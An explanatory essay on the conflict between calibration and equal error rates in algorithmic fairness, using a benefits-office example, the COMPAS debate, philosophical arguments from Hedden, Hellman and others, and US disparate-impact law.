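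Missing outcomes can hide the conflict. Suppose the benefits office checks only flagged claims. Its auditor then sees 500 claims from A, 400 of them with errors, and 200 from B, 160 of them with errors. The predictive value is 80% in both groups. Because every checked claim was flagged, both groups also have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. The checked claims therefore satisfy both predictive parity and error-rate balance, even though a fifth of the flags are wrong. This is consistent with the theorem because the base rate among the checked claims is 80% in both groups. In the full table, the false negative rates are still 20% for A and 50% for B, but nobody has checked the claims that contain the missed errors.

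*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves more generally that a gap of zero among accepted people does not establish a gap of zero in the population. If the auditor compares the share of positive people accepted in each group, the gap among accepted people is always zero and therefore uninformative. Training only on accepted people carries a related risk. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which the retrained model ends up as far as possible from the one complete data would produce, even though its decisions change nobody's behaviour.

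The office could fill the gaps with predictions, but wrong predictions distort the error rates more in the group where it has checked fewer claims. Suppose it estimates that 10% of unflagged claims in each group contain an error, when 20% do. It will count 450 errors in A instead of 500, and 240 in B instead of 320. The false negative rates will appear to be 11% and 33%. The office misses 80 errors in B and only 50 in A because B has more unflagged claims. It would do better to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. If staff opened 100 from each group, they would find about 20 errors in each sample and could estimate every rate in the full table. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous.

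Valdrighi and colleagues allow for two kinds of missing outcome. An unopened claim either contains an error or doesn't, even if nobody checks it. A detained defendant has no record of behaviour on release, so the auditor has to ask what the person would have done if released. Any set of answers gives a complete table, and the conflict holds for that table unless one of the theorem's exceptions applies. The missing outcomes make the size of the gaps uncertain, but they do not make both criteria achievable.

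The length of the follow-up also affects which outcomes an auditor sees. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) reanalyzed the Broward County data, accounting for people who went back into custody for non-criminal violations before any new arrest. It compared racial groups within each COMPAS risk category over time and found no detectable difference in the early months, but after about nine months a difference appeared among people rated low risk. Whether "low risk" appears to mean the same thing in both groups can therefore depend on how long the auditor waits.

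### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know (the *construct space*) from what anyone can measure (the *observed space*). A college might care about perseverance but have only the answers to a questionnaire. Friedler and colleagues apply the distinction to the facts that go into a decision, but it also applies to outcomes, since arrests are not the same as offences and staff records of errors are not the same as the errors themselves.

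Friedler and colleagues argue that every claim to fairness rests on an assumption about the construct, because nobody can observe it directly. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the respect that matters, so a recorded difference between them comes from the measurement.

Suppose half the claims in each group actually contain an error, and the office's flags work equally well in both groups. But the staff who check B's claims are less familiar with the kinds of income B reports, and they miss 36% of the errors, in flagged and unflagged claims alike.

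| | A | B in reality | B on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 500 | 500 | 320 |
| Flagged, with errors | 400 | 400 | 256 |
| Flagged, correct | 100 | 100 | 244 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The recorded base rates are 50% and 32%, as in the original example, but here the whole difference comes from poor recording. In reality, the flags satisfy both predictive parity and error-rate balance. Judged by the recorded errors, they seem unfair to B, because nearly half of B's flags look mistaken. If the office recalibrated its scores to the recorded errors, it would lower the score of a flagged claim in B from 0.80 to 0.51, and its scores would no longer match the real error rates.

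The theorem holds for both the recorded outcome and the actual one. It rules out achieving both calibration and equal error rates for the recorded outcome, where the base rates differ, but not for the actual outcome, where they are equal. It doesn't determine which outcome the office should use.

Simulations show similar effects. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to a biased record as the bias grew, while its calibration to the true outcome steadily worsened. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that when false fraud labels inflated one group's recorded fraud rate, they also skewed false positive rates against that group.

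As the proof showed, equal base rates allow a score to be calibrated and have equal error rates, but do not guarantee it. The gaps that ProPublica found might therefore remain even if Black and white defendants in fact reoffended equally often. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, tested this possibility on the COMPAS data. They supposed that the arrest record was accurate for Black defendants but missed enough white reoffenders, 12% of all white defendants, to account for the whole difference in base rates. The true error rates then depend on how many of these hidden reoffenders COMPAS had flagged. For most possible numbers the gaps were larger than on the record, and at least one of the two had to be as large as before. For example, the recorded false negative rate was already higher for white defendants, and it would rise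 further if most of the hidden reoffenders had low scores.

Arrest records do not always exaggerate offending by Black people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined police reports of violent offences in 16 American states. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates for murder and rape, but for robbery and assault the rates were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places with larger shares of Black offenders. The drug arrest figures that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite point in the opposite direction, so an auditor cannot apply one correction to every kind of offence.

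### Decisions that change the outcome

The theorem describes a fixed set of outcomes, but institutions can influence outcomes. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts that nobody can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. Green objects that the debate is limited to the moment of decision, even though reformers could change what comes before and after it.

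Reforms before the decision could reduce the differences in base rates, which Green attributes to racial oppression and not only to biased measurement. For pretrial detention, Green suggests widening access to education, welfare and affordable housing, and decriminalizing some conduct. Han and colleagues offer tentative support: they suggest that housing, employment and social support might explain the late difference among low-risk defendants, but they did not test those causes. After the decision, courts could reduce the harm that follows from a high-risk prediction by detaining fewer people or responding to risk with practical help. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending.

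If the earlier reforms made base rates equal, they would create one of the theorem's exceptions. Changing what happens after a prediction does not change the arithmetic. If a flag at the benefits office led to a helpful phone call instead of a suspended payment, the gap in error rates would remain, but a mistaken flag would take ten minutes of the claimant's time instead of leaving them without a month's rent. Green's proposal is therefore a way to change the situation or make the conflict less harmful, and an office that must decide today's claims still faces the conflict. Green also rejects perfect prediction as a goal. A perfect risk tool would meet both criteria, but courts that relied on it would still detain a larger share of Black defendants.

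Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show how an institution could equalize base rates through incentives. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, knowing how the institution makes decisions. Someone complies if

personal cost of complying ≤ r × (chance of a favourable decision if they comply − chance if they do not)

where r is how much the favourable decision is worth to them. The institution first equalizes error rates, which makes the bracket the same for both groups. It then sets r separately for each group so that equal shares comply. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the predictive values are equal too.

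Suppose careful claimants have an 80% chance of avoiding a flag and careless ones a 20% chance, so the bracket is 0.6. If a flag costs a claimant 100 dollars, people will take care if it costs them at most 60 dollars. Now suppose that taking care costs everyone in A 30 dollars more than it costs their counterparts in B, perhaps because the form is not in their first language. To get the same share of careful claimants in A, the office must raise the cost of a flag there to 150 dollars. Both statistical criteria then hold, but a flag costs claimants 50% more in A than in B.

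Penn and Patty prove that unequal penalties or rewards are necessary when complying is systematically harder for one group. Otherwise, equal ones can be enough, though sometimes only if they discourage compliance. The model applies to behaviour people can still choose, such as filling in a form, not to a past offence or a medical condition. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) also proposes resolving the conflict by steering the population, through policies that reduce inequities over the long term.

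Predictions can also change outcomes in ways that spoil an audit. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a predictor can meet a fairness criterion in training but fail it in use, because using it changes the outcomes. Suppose the staff in the earlier example, who phone suspicious claimants, call everyone the office flags and correct half the errors in those claims before anyone records them. The corrected claims then count as false positives, so the recorded predictive value falls from 80% to 40% in both groups. The recorded false positive rate rises from 20% to 43% in A and from 5.9% to 16% in B, although the office has flagged the same claims. To avoid this, the paper recommends predicting what would happen under a specified course of action, such as making no call.

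### Tests of how a decision is reached

A procedure can pass a process-level test and still have unequal error rates, as the late-paperwork example showed. One such test is the name swap, which changes only a name that suggests the person's group. A procedure can pass it on every claim and still have the whole forced gap. Suppose a benefits reviewer checks only whether the stated income matches the wage slips, and scores a claim 0.8 if it doesn't and 0.2 if it does. The figures don't match in 500 of A's claims and 200 of B's. In each group, 80% of the mismatched claims contain an error, compared with 20% of the others. The reviewer never reads the name, so swapping it changes none of the 2,000 scores. But the scores are the same as in the original example, so the false positive rates are still 20% for A and 5.9% for B, and the forced gap is still 0.132.

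With these scores, a reviewer who treats both groups identically can equalize the error rates only by flagging the same share of claims at 0.8 as at 0.2, which makes the flags useless. Reich and Vijaykumar's method equalizes them, but it treats the same score differently in A and B, so changing a claimant's stated group would sometimes change whether the claim is flagged.

Treating like cases alike does not close the gap either. Friedler and colleagues express this principle as a requirement that people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. It requires nothing for people who are far apart, so a group with more mismatched claims can have more flags. The reviewer treats similar files alike, but whether similar people are treated alike depends on how accurately the files describe them. Friedler and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee similar treatment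 for similar people without assuming some accuracy.

A model can also do well on calibration and fail a swap test. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five language models to rate the urgency of emergency patients, using a male and a female version of each case. Depending on the model, the two ratings differed in 10% to 44% of pairs. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different ratings, it rated the female version less urgent about twice as often as the male version. Yet its calibration against later hospital admissions differed by only 0.013 between women and men. For another model, Gemini 3 Flash, removing names, ages and genders from the prompts cut the share of pairs with different ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it rated an identical case twice.

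A model's answer can change for reasons other than the person's group. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested a model on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed about 15% of its answers, and harmlessly rewording one sentence changed almost as many. If a model is merely unstable, its changes should favour each group about equally often. The two-to-one imbalance in DeepSeek's ratings is therefore better evidence of bias than the number of ratings that changed.

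## Are both criteria really requirements of fairness?

The theorem creates a moral conflict only if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues gave reasons for wanting each, and concluded that critics can always find some ground for calling a set of risk scores biased. Chouldechova was more guarded and treated fairness as a social and ethical idea, not a statistical one. Several philosophers and statisticians have since argued that one of the criteria is not a requirement of fairness. If they are right, an office can meet the real requirement, and it does nothing wrong by failing the other criterion.

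### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden looks for an indisputably fair predictor and checks which criteria it fails. If a fair predictor can fail a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

The example uses coins that land heads with different probabilities, each labeled with its true probability. Everyone receives a coin at random and then goes, also at random, to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and classifies anyone with a score above 0.5 as a "heads person". It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor can be expected to do as well.

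Room 1 has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room 2 has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads people) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
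| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Heads people among the unflagged | 1/8 = 12.5% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Share flagged | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Flags per heads person | 1.2 | 1.0 |

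The scores are calibrated in both rooms, because a coin labelled 0.75 lands heads three times in four whichever room its owner is in. Every other measure listed below the base rate differs between the rooms. These gaps arise because the coins in Room 1 are easier to predict. The impossibility theorem does not explain them, since the base rates are equal. Yet nobody in either room seems to have a complaint, so Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of these ten equalities. Predictive parity is one of them, so the argument undermines Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as well as ProPublica's accusation.

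Hedden argues that even if people won or lost money depending on their predictions, the predictor would still not treat anyone differently because of their room. This is a reply to the objection that a prediction cannot be unfair if nobody acts on it. The argument also works without coins. If we randomly assign the people scored by any calibrated predictor of reoffending to two rooms, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but not because the predictor is unfair to anyone on account of their room.

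The example does not count against calibration, but that does not make calibration a requirement of fairness. Hedden endorses it only tentatively, for the usual reason that a score should be equally good evidence about both groups. Calibration can also conflict with a rule against using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in Room 1 have a 10% chance of heads and all those in Room 2 have a 30% chance. A calibrated score then has to depend on the room. Hedden would sooner give up that rule than calibration.

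### Replies to the coin case

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that the label on a coin describes only that coin, whose probability one could find by tossing it many times. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to estimate the risk from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues compare basing a driver's car insurance premium only on that driver's own record with basing it on data about many drivers, including people of similar age and the same sex. Many philosophers think it at least somewhat wrong to judge people by what others like them have done. If so, such predictions need a justification, and part of it might be that the harm from mistakes falls evenly on different groups. Equal error rates could then be necessary for tools like COMPAS even though they are unnecessary for coins.

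This shows a gap in the coin argument but does not show that equal error rates are necessary. Viganò and colleagues do not say which criterion would make the harm proportionate. The objection also seems not to apply to Hedden's version with a predictor of reoffending, because such a predictor does rely on data about other people.

The example also depends on what counts as chance. Hedden states the criteria in terms of expected rates, so that a fair predictor cannot fail because of a run of lucky tosses. But people are also assigned to rooms at random. Before they are assigned, the two rooms have the same expected error rates, and with thousands of people in each, the actual rates would almost certainly be close. The predictor fails only if we treat the room assignments as fixed and only the tosses as random. A defender of error-rate balance could accept a chance imbalance between two rooms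 and still object to a gap between two races that recurs every year.

Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects people's circumstances, but he argues that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. His example does refute the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups. It leaves open the narrower claim that they must be equal between groups such as races or sexes, because it contains no such groups.

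### Error rates and the spread of risk

Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. He therefore rejects the assumption that a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates is a trade-off between two important things. One possible reason for this view is that, in the benefits office, an honest claimant in A whose file scores 0.8 would also score 0.8 in B. The higher false positive rate in A therefore reflects the mix of files there, not worse treatment of any particular file.

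In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel explain how error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker applies one cut-off to accurate risk scores. People near the cut-off face the same standard in every group. But error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off, and groups differ in how many such people they have. A gap in error rates may therefore reflect how risk is spread within each group more than the quality of the decisions.

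The benefits office could close its gap in false positive rates without helping anyone. The rates are 20% in A (100 of 500 correct claims) and 5.9% in B. Suppose 1,200 more people from A file claims so simple that they are obviously correct, and the office passes them all. It now flags 100 of 1,700 correct claims in A, which is also 5.9%. But it still wrongly flags the original 100 people, on the same evidence as before.

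Predictive parity, which compares how often decisions prove right, has a similar weakness to equal error rates. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, point out that minority and white borrowers may repay at different rates even if a lender holds them to the same standard. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that such comparisons can mislead in practice.

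These arguments are strongest when changing a person's group would leave their file unchanged. That is true when the groups are rooms, and when the office records a claimant's group wrongly. It may be false of an honest claimant in A whose paperwork is late because the form is not in their first language. If this person had grown up in B, their file might have been different. The office did not hold the claimant's group against them, but the claimant may be objecting to its use of late paperwork as a sign of error.

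### Hellman's defence of error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe, whereas error rates bear on what to do, so the two criteria don't measure rival kinds of fairness. Suppose a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should vote to acquit John if he is on trial for a crime, but should find against him if Bill is suing him. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but the right action differs because wrongly convicting someone of a crime is much worse than wrongly making them pay damages.

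On this view, fairness between groups requires giving false positives and false negatives the same relative weight for each group. If juries convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but convicted white defendants only when guilt was proven beyond reasonable doubt, they would be treating false positives as less serious for Black defendants. Hellman therefore recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups. For COMPAS, ProPublica's figures give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

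Hellman concedes that different ratios do not prove that anyone applied different standards. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met, a court using its ordinary standard of proof would free far more of them than it frees after careful investigations. The benefits office applies the same cut-off to both groups, but its ratio is 1 in A and 0.12 in B. Still, Hellman thinks an unequal ratio gives a decision-maker two reasons to look further when one of the groups has suffered discrimination. The records may be biased, and the cost of improving them is easier to justify when the consequences are so uneven. Or the records may be accurate and the decision may *compound* an earlier injustice. If Black children attended worse schools and left early, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, a court that relies on that prediction treats people worse because others treated them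 badly before.

In Hellman's example, women and men take an exam. An A is correct for 75% of the women who receive it and 76% of the men, and a C is correct for 70% of the women and 72% of the men. Yet only 6 of 66 well-prepared women get a C, compared with 22 of 38 well-prepared men. The misgraded men might leave better jobs open for badly prepared men who never took the exam, but Hellman argues that this would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The same reasoning applies to the suggestion that mistakenly detaining Black defendants is acceptable if it protects other Black people from crime.

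Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that a fair procedure can have unequal error rates, and Hedden allows that the inequality may be evidence of unfairness. Since neither requires a fair procedure to meet both criteria, the conflict between the criteria doesn't make either position contradictory. They differ over how much unequal error rates should trouble a decision-maker, and over whether calibration is a matter of fairness at all.

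### Is calibration a requirement?

Lippert-Rasmussen observes in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that, in ordinary hiring, people do not assume an employer is unfairly biased merely because its judgments are not calibrated across groups. Loi and Heitz (2022) give a mixed answer to the question in their title, *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* They use Lippert-Rasmussen's account of discrimination, on which treating someone worse because they belong to a socially important group is wrongful only if the practice leaves that group worse off or comes from hostility or contempt.

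One argument for calibration involves two people choosing films. Enjoying a film is worth 1 to them, disliking it is worth -1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the chance of enjoyment is above 50%. Ann's recommendation scores are calibrated, but Bob trusts scores that are not, so he will sometimes watch films he should have skipped and skip films he should have watched. Similarly, if the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, men will usually be worse off.

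Equal error rates would not protect them. Suppose men and women are misled into watching a film equally often, but the men are misled into films they have a 10% chance of liking and the women into films they have a 40% chance of liking. If watching a film they like is worth 1 and watching one they dislike is worth −1, a man loses 0.8 on average from each mistake and a woman loses 0.2.

In a contrasting case, a judge decides on parole using the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The labels come from calibrated scores, but the cut-offs differ for men and women to equalize error rates, so the labels are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, refusing parole to someone who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not have reoffended are refused parole equally often, so neither sex is worse off.

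That result depends on averaging the harm only over people who would not reoffend, as Loi and Heitz note. The benefits office's partly random rule gives both groups a false positive rate of 13.5%, but about 68 of every 1,000 claimants in A have a correct claim flagged, compared with 92 in B, so the average harm across all claimants is greater in B. Even in a case designed to favour equal error rates, whether the groups are harmed equally depends on whose harm is averaged.

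*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that a calibrated score cannot mean the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose half the claims in A that score 0.8 are handwritten, and that 70% of these contain an error, compared with 90% of the typed ones. The score is calibrated for A as a whole but overstates the risk for people in A who write by hand. To mean the same for everyone, a score would have to be calibrated in every group to which anyone belongs, and only a perfect predictor can achieve that. The argument damages the idea of a score that means the same for everyone, but it is less damaging to the case for calibration between two particular groups. If a score is calibrated in both A and B, an official should still read it the same way in each.

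Calibration may also take little effort to achieve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, prove that in many settings, training a model only to predict well also makes it calibrated by group. A developer who shows that a model is calibrated may therefore have shown only that it was trained competently. As a model gets closer to the best possible use of its evidence, it violates equal error rates more strongly. This is consistent with the finding that better evidence narrows the gap, because here the evidence stays the same.

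Calibration can be weakened instead of abandoned. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which can hold alongside equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. But an official who needs the score to be an accurate probability would still need calibration.

### Separate standards for prediction and allocation

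The philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes treating prediction and allocation as two stages with different standards. A prediction should be accurate and free of systematic error against a group. An allocation distributes benefits or burdens, and should follow principles of distributive justice. A criterion that applies to one stage need not apply to the other. The benefits office, for example, might require calibration in its scores and equal error rates in its flags.

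The office can meet both criteria, as Reich and Vijaykumar showed, but only by treating the same score differently in the two groups. Suppose it delays payments according to risk, by ten days for a score of 1, eight for 0.8 and two for 0.2. Honest claimants then wait 3.2 days on average in A and 2.4 in B. If the office makes every delay in B 36% longer, honest claimants wait an average of 3.2 days in both groups, and claimants with errors wait an average of 6.8. The scores are still calibrated, but a claimant with a score of 0.8 now waits eight days in A and almost eleven in B.

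Beigang's distinction removes the contradiction only where the office has two outputs and is free to connect them differently for A and B. If a reviewer issues only a flag, which colleagues use to judge how suspicious a claim is and which also stops the payment, that flag cannot meet both standards when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The conflict also remains if the law requires the office to treat equal scores equally. Hellman concludes that American law does not permit a different cut-off for each race, although it may allow designers to use race in working out which facts predict best for each group.

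### Weighing the criteria

A decision-maker could instead treat both criteria as matters of degree. Elzayn and Goldin measure miscalibration by taking the difference between the groups' shares of positives at each score, then averaging these differences with more weight on scores that are common in both groups. A small calibration failure then counts for less than a large one, and the decision-maker can weigh it against a gap in error rates.

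Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that the sum should take a particular form. Imagine one adviser for each measure of accuracy or fairness, who cares about nothing else. The office must choose between two tools whose performance is uncertain, and every adviser is indifferent between them. Kinney's central assumption is that the office should then be indifferent too. From this, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that

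overall value = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where each u is the value of a given result on one measure and each w is the weight of that measure. The argument does not supply the weights, which Kinney leaves to moral and political debate.

One objection is that two tools can look equally good to every adviser even though only one risks a disastrous result. Kinney answers that such risks matter when the advisers are real people whose welfare is at stake, but these advisers are imaginary. This answer is weaker for fairness than for accuracy, because a measure of error rates represents the complaints of real people.

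Kinney applies the formula to COMPAS, using two measures of accuracy and one of fairness. The fairness measure is the gap between Black defendants (44%) and others (29%) in what Kinney calls false negative rates, though the figures appear to be average risk scores among defendants who did not reoffend. The gap is 0.145 before rounding. Each measure's value is 1 divided by its shortfall from a perfect result, which gives 6.90 for fairness and 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy. COMPAS therefore looks best to someone who cares only about fairness, which is odd given ProPublica's findings. Kinney then takes the logarithm of the fairness value, which lowers it to 1.93, and COMPAS now looks best to someone who cares only about one of the accuracy measures.

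The first ranking depends partly on units. If we measured the gap as 14.5 percentage points instead of 0.145, the formula would give it a value of 0.07 instead of 6.90. Kinney warns that the weights may have to correct for differences of scale, and regards the formula mainly as a way to compare tools. The calculation also leaves out calibration, so it does not weigh calibration against equal error rates.

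The benefits office can make that comparison for its original rule and the partly random rule that equalizes error rates.

| | Original rule | Rule with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per 100 claims | 20 | 26.8 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 14.1 points | 0 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 30 points | 0 |
| Gap in predictive value | 0 | 14.7 points |

The office could score each rule by adding its mistakes per 100 claims to a weighted sum of its gaps, and prefer the rule with the lower total. If it counts only the gap in false positive rates, it should switch to equal error rates once a percentage point of that gap matters more than about half a mistake. If it also counts the gap in predictive value, with the same weight, it should keep the original rule however large that weight is. If it adds the gap in false negative rates as well, it should switch once a point matters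 more than about a quarter of a mistake. The choice of measures can therefore determine which rule the office should use, even when everyone agrees on how to add them up.

### What each position costs

If the office gives up equal error rates, an honest claimant in A can ask why it flags honest people in A more than three times as often as honest people in B. The office can answer that four in five claims with the same score contain an error, and that it would have flagged the same file from B. This is a good answer if the evidence is sound. If the file looks suspicious only because of a confusing form or an earlier injustice, the claimant can fairly ask the office to find better evidence or to make a mistaken flag less harmful.

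Giving up predictive parity to equalize error rates leads to a different complaint. Under the partly random rule, the office flags 64 claims in B that score 0.2, about 51 of which are correct. It passes 160 claims in A that score 0.8, about 128 of which contain errors. One of those claimants in B can ask why the office stopped a low-risk payment while letting so many high-risk ones through. The office would have to answer that it was equalizing error rates, which doesn't help this claimant and has little to do with their claim.

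If the office weighs the two criteria against each other, both complaints count for something. But whichever rule it chooses, it has to tell one claimant that the other's complaint counted for more, and it can justify that only by justifying the weights it gave the criteria.

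## Does choosing the criterion by context escape the conflict?

An office that cannot meet both criteria might choose between them according to the setting. The proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova only rule out meeting both on the same decisions. If the office equalizes error rates where it suspends payments, and calibrates its scores where it passes them to someone else, no single decision has to satisfy both criteria. Courts do something similar when they apply different standards of proof in criminal and civil trials, as in Hellman's example of the juror.

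The theorem gives some support to choosing the criterion by context. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that if the same set of tests applied to every use, every algorithm would fail at least one of them, and that a measure which matters in one setting may express no important value in another. Demirchyan advises legislators to apply each definition of fairness only to the algorithms it suits.

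### Which criterion suits which setting?

Each criterion is usually matched to a context according to whose complaint it addresses. If a flag leads to punishment, for example, the usual choice is to equalize false positive rates. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes several arguments for equalizing error rates. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label harms a person more than a low-risk one, a gap in error rates leads to a gap in average harm between the groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro argued that requiring equal error rates gives an institution a motive to collect better evidence about a group for which its evidence is weak, because it cannot let the resulting mistakes fall on that group alone.

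If a flag brings help, as in medical screening, false negative rates should be equal. Demirchyan considers a test for a life-threatening condition that is more common in one group. Forcing the test to flag both groups equally often would make it less accurate and endanger the group at greater risk. Demirchyan concludes that accuracy should guide ideas of fairness in diagnosis. This differs somewhat from requiring equal false negative rates, so people who agree about the setting can still disagree about the criterion.

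Calibration suits a score that someone else will act on. According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, most specialists in risk assessment take this view of their own tools, which they think should give a judge accurate information rather than correct for the injustices that produced the differences between groups. Skeem and Lowenkamp add that some other comparisons, such as whether a tool is equally accurate in each group, are not well defined when the tool is poorly calibrated.

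Punishment and screening each call for equality in only one kind of error, so choosing the criterion by context can avoid some of the conflict. Chouldechova's identity allows any two of the predictive value, the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups, if the evidence is good enough. A court could therefore have both equal false positive rates and predictive parity if it accepted unequal false negative rates.

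In some settings the right answer may be to make no prediction. Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. A brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court used the conflict between fairness measures as an argument against risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system. But a court that punishes only past conduct still has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether the defendant did it. If the share of guilty defendants differs between two groups, a guilty verdict cannot be equally reliable in both while each error rate is also the same across the groups, unless the court never convicts an innocent person. The conflict would still exist, although nobody could measure it without knowing who was guilty.

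### Criteria in discrimination law

American employment law has matched a statistical test to a particular setting for about half a century. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, although neither had much to do with the jobs. The Court held that a neutral requirement can be unlawful if it falls more harshly on one group, which lawyers call *disparate impact*, even when the employer meant no harm.

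A disparate-impact case has three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a difference between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller difference.

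For the first step, federal agencies have long compared selection rates. Narla explains that under the *four-fifths rule*, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. Demirchyan notes that this comparison applies statistical parity, which holds that groups should be selected at the same rate. When base rates differ, statistical parity conflicts with both calibration and error-rate balance.

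Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups with the same figures as the benefits office, so that 500 in A and 680 in B would do the job well. If the employer rejects everyone with a score of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of doing the job badly, it hires 500 people from A and 800 from B. A's selection rate is then 62.5% of B's, below the four-fifths threshold. But an employer who predicted perfectly would hire 500 and 680, and A's rate would still be only 73.5% of B's. That employer would satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance but fail the four-fifths comparison. It would then have to justify its method, which should be easy. Failing the comparison is therefore a reason to examine a practice, and whether the practice is lawful depends on the later steps. The third step comes close to separating a forced gap from an avoidable one, since an equally effective practice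 with a smaller effect shows that some of the gap was unnecessary.

Different areas of law use different tests. Narla points out that the American statute on credit discrimination does not adopt the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidance on employment. The direction of the comparison also depends on what the model predicts, because a low rate of positive predictions is bad for a group if the outcome is passing a bar exam but good if it is defaulting on a loan.

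In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. These 1978 rules tell employers how to justify a selection procedure with an adverse impact. The office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Justice Department gave aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores as examples of what employers may use under this interpretation.

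The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then announced a plan to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the proposal to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules.

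Other agencies have made similar changes. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department will treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

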